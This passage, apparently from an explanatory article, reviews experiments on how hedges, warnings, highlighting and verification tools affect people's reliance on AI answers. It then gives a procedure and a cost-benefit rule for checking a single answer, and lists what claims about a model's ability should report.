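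People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). One of these contradictory explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may be partly due to the questions. Kim and colleagues note that a smaller study by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition, also found that explanations increase reliance and that inconsistencies can reduce it.

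Highlighting the doubtful facts in an answer can help readers if the right facts are highlighted. In an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people used an AI search tool to choose between cars. On a comparison where the model tended to make mistakes, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting. Highlighting low-confidence facts raised this to 53%, and highlighting high-confidence facts as well raised it to 58%. Accuracy on two routine tasks stayed high in every group. The shading that Villavicencio and colleagues tested had no such benefit, perhaps because models often give high probabilities to wrong words.

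### Aids that affect right answers too

A hedge lowers trust in whatever answer it accompanies. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". If a model hedged at random, people would rely less on its right and wrong answers alike. Hedging helps only if the model hedges more on wrong answers, as it did when Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence.

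Villavicencio and colleagues took many of their measures from an earlier experiment on hedging. In it, 404 people answered medical questions, most of them with help from a search assistant that was wrong half the time. People whose assistant began some answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me" got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those whose assistant never hedged. People whose assistant used impersonal phrases like "It's unclear, but" got 68%, which was not reliably better than with no hedging.

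The first-person hedges lowered people's accuracy only slightly when the assistant was right, from 92% to 89%, and raised it from 44% to 52% when the assistant was wrong. Impersonal hedges lowered accuracy from 95% to 83% when the assistant was right. People who worked without the assistant did best overall, at 74%, so even first-person hedging only reduced the harm done by a very inaccurate assistant.

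General warnings have the weakest and most mixed record of the measures that Blanchard and colleagues review. The most encouraging result comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of GPT-3.5's answers from 1 to 5. A warning that answers might contain inaccurate information lowered the average rating of subtly false answers from 3.29 to 3.13 and of blatantly false ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Ratings of correct answers stayed at about 4.0. But the researchers had told the model to invent falsehoods, such as a neon green sun, which are easier to spot than ordinary mistakes.

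The study that found people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot also tested a disclaimer. In it, 508 German adults read a chatbot's accurate advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half of them were told that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the advice. More than half of the participants failed a question about what the introduction had told them, but excluding those participants made little difference to the results. The disclaimer might have helped more if the advice had been wrong, which the experiment didn't test. But in another trial in Blanchard and colleagues' review, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

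Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the model's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such measures on nutrition decisions and concluded that they can reduce overreliance. Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people logic and estimation problems. In one condition, the model's advice implied the answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. This reduced overreliance in some cases, as did showing a permanent disclaimer and highlighting uncertain words. But none of the three generally made people better at relying on the model when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that added effort can lower reliance on good advice as well as bad.

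Tools that check the answer seem more promising, but people have to use them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that checked the evidence, and others could choose whether to press it. Trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those with the option did so. Every answer was false, so the experiment didn't test whether the button would also lower trust in true ones.

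### Checking a single answer

These results suggest that a reader should spend less effort on adopting a generally suspicious attitude and more on finding what might be wrong with the answer at hand. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Find out how often the system has been right on similar questions.
2. Find the step that carries the difficulty.
3. Check that step, and the citations it depends on, independently of the model.
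4. Ask the question again in a fresh session and compare the answers.

A model's record gives a starting probability of success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, so someone who asks it to prove a similar statement might start at 70%. But with only ten problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The test problems should also be about as hard as the reader's, and the reader should use the same harness as the test.

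A model's accuracy when tested alone may be the wrong basis for trust if people have to interpret its answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which Bean and colleagues gave medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

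The second step takes the most judgment, because models tend to gloss over the hardest part of an argument. It helps to ask what made the question hard and then look for where the answer deals with it. If a model estimates how many hospital beds a city will need in 2040, the multiplication is easy and the hard part is deciding how long a typical stay will be, so rechecking the multiplication would be of little use. A reader who can't find the hard step should treat the answer as unchecked, even if the rest turns out to be right.

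A reader can check an answer without relying on the model's explanation by redoing the calculation, looking for a counterexample or opening the cited paper at the stated page. It is best to do this before rereading the explanation, which might be persuasive enough to make the reader miss a gap in the argument.

A fresh session matters because it excludes the model's first answer and the reader's comments on it. The new question should not reveal that answer or the result the reader hopes for, since models often follow such hints. If the two sessions disagree, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, but it does make an answer more likely to be right. On the short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used, about 53% of GPT-5's answers were right, compared with about 75% of those where two attempts agreed. A different model is less likely to repeat the same mistake,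 but separate systems can run on the same model. Two of the systems in First Proof relied on much the same false lemma because both ran on GPT-5.5 Pro.

### Why not ask the model whether it is sure?

Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is quicker, but a model can easily say yes whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that it says yes to 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.12, so a yes would raise a 70% chance of being right to about 72%. A no is more informative, but models also often abandon right answers when challenged.

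Kim and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a small study that preceded their main experiment. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then had them try the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking how confident it was, asking why it might be wrong, or telling it to try again. People gave the same final answer both times in 44 of 47 cases. In the other three, they changed a wrong answer to a right one, although in one of these ChatGPT was still wrong.

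Participants' confidence changed more than their answers did. It rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and some people said it rose because ChatGPT had repeated itself. Most of the first answers were right, which left little room for improvement, and 16 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Follow-up questions helped when they produced something to check. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and found the right answer by asking about each fact separately.

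### When is a check worth its cost?

A check is worthwhile if

chance of error × cost of an uncaught error > cost of checking

If a two-hour check would catch an error that would otherwise waste 40 hours, the reader should check whenever the chance of error is above 2/40, or 5%. The proof from GPT-6 Astra has a 30% chance of error, far above this threshold. Even at the optimistic end of the confidence interval, the chance is about 7%, which is still above 5%, so the small number of test problems doesn't affect the decision.

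Readers can also lose time by distrusting correct answers. Suppose doing the work without the model would take 20 hours. If a check finds an error, the reader still has to spend those 20 hours. If nobody catches the error, the reader loses the same 20 hours plus the 40 wasted hours. The table gives the average time each choice takes, assuming the check is always right.

| Chance of error | Use without checking | Check first | Ignore the model |
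|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 20 hours |
| 5% | 3 hours | 3 hours | 20 hours |
| 30% | 18 hours | 8 hours | 20 hours |
| 95% | 57 hours | 21 hours | 20 hours |

In this example, ignoring the model's answers is the best choice only when more than 90% of them are wrong. When 5% are wrong, someone who ignores them loses an average of 17 hours per question. Even when 30% are wrong, using the answers unchecked is slightly better than ignoring them, though checking them is better than either.

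Real checks are imperfect. If the two-hour check catches only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 10%. If it catches all of them but also rejects 5% of right answers, each of which then takes 20 hours to replace, the threshold rises to about 7%. Quick checks can be worthwhile even if they catch few errors. Looking up a citation might take ten minutes and reveal a fifth of the errors in a certain kind of answer. With 40 hours at stake, the lookup would be worth doing above a 2% chance of error, so it makes sense to do it before any slower check.

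Hours are a poor measure of an error that could injure someone or end a career. Courts have punished lawyers for filing invented precedents. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the courts treated these filings as failures of professional verification and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. A public database listed 1,434 cases involving hallucinated legal material by May 2026. An error can also harm someone other than the reader. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore include harm to other people when weighing an error.

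### What a claim about ability should state

A researcher or company that claims a model can do something should give readers enough detail to rule out the other explanations for its success. The most important details are:

- **Attempts and budget.** With more of both, GPT-6 Astra solved five of Epoch AI's Erdős problems instead of two.
- **Selection.** Readers need to know how the researchers chose the problems and which results they left out.
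- **Human help.** This includes choosing the best attempt, suggesting a method and passing drafts between systems, as OpenAI did in the first round of First Proof.
- **Harness.** The report should describe the prompt, the tools and the time limit, since GPT-6 Astra's results in First Proof varied so much between harnesses.
- **Verification.** The report should say who checked the results, whether they were independent of the developer, what they checked, and how often such checks miss errors.

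Researchers should also report where they looked for earlier solutions, because experts can confirm that an answer is correct without noticing that someone has already published it.

A claim that "the model can prove research-level results" might then become "with one attempt per problem, 24 hours and no human help, the model proved 12 of 40 unpublished statements, according to three outside referees for each proof". Readers could use this invented claim to estimate a success rate of about 30% on similar problems, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 17% to 47%, and other researchers would have enough detail to attempt a comparable test.

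When a report leaves out one of these details, readers should not assume the most favourable value. An impressive proof reported without the number of attempts could have come from one attempt or a thousand. The same details matter when someone claims that a model can't do something.
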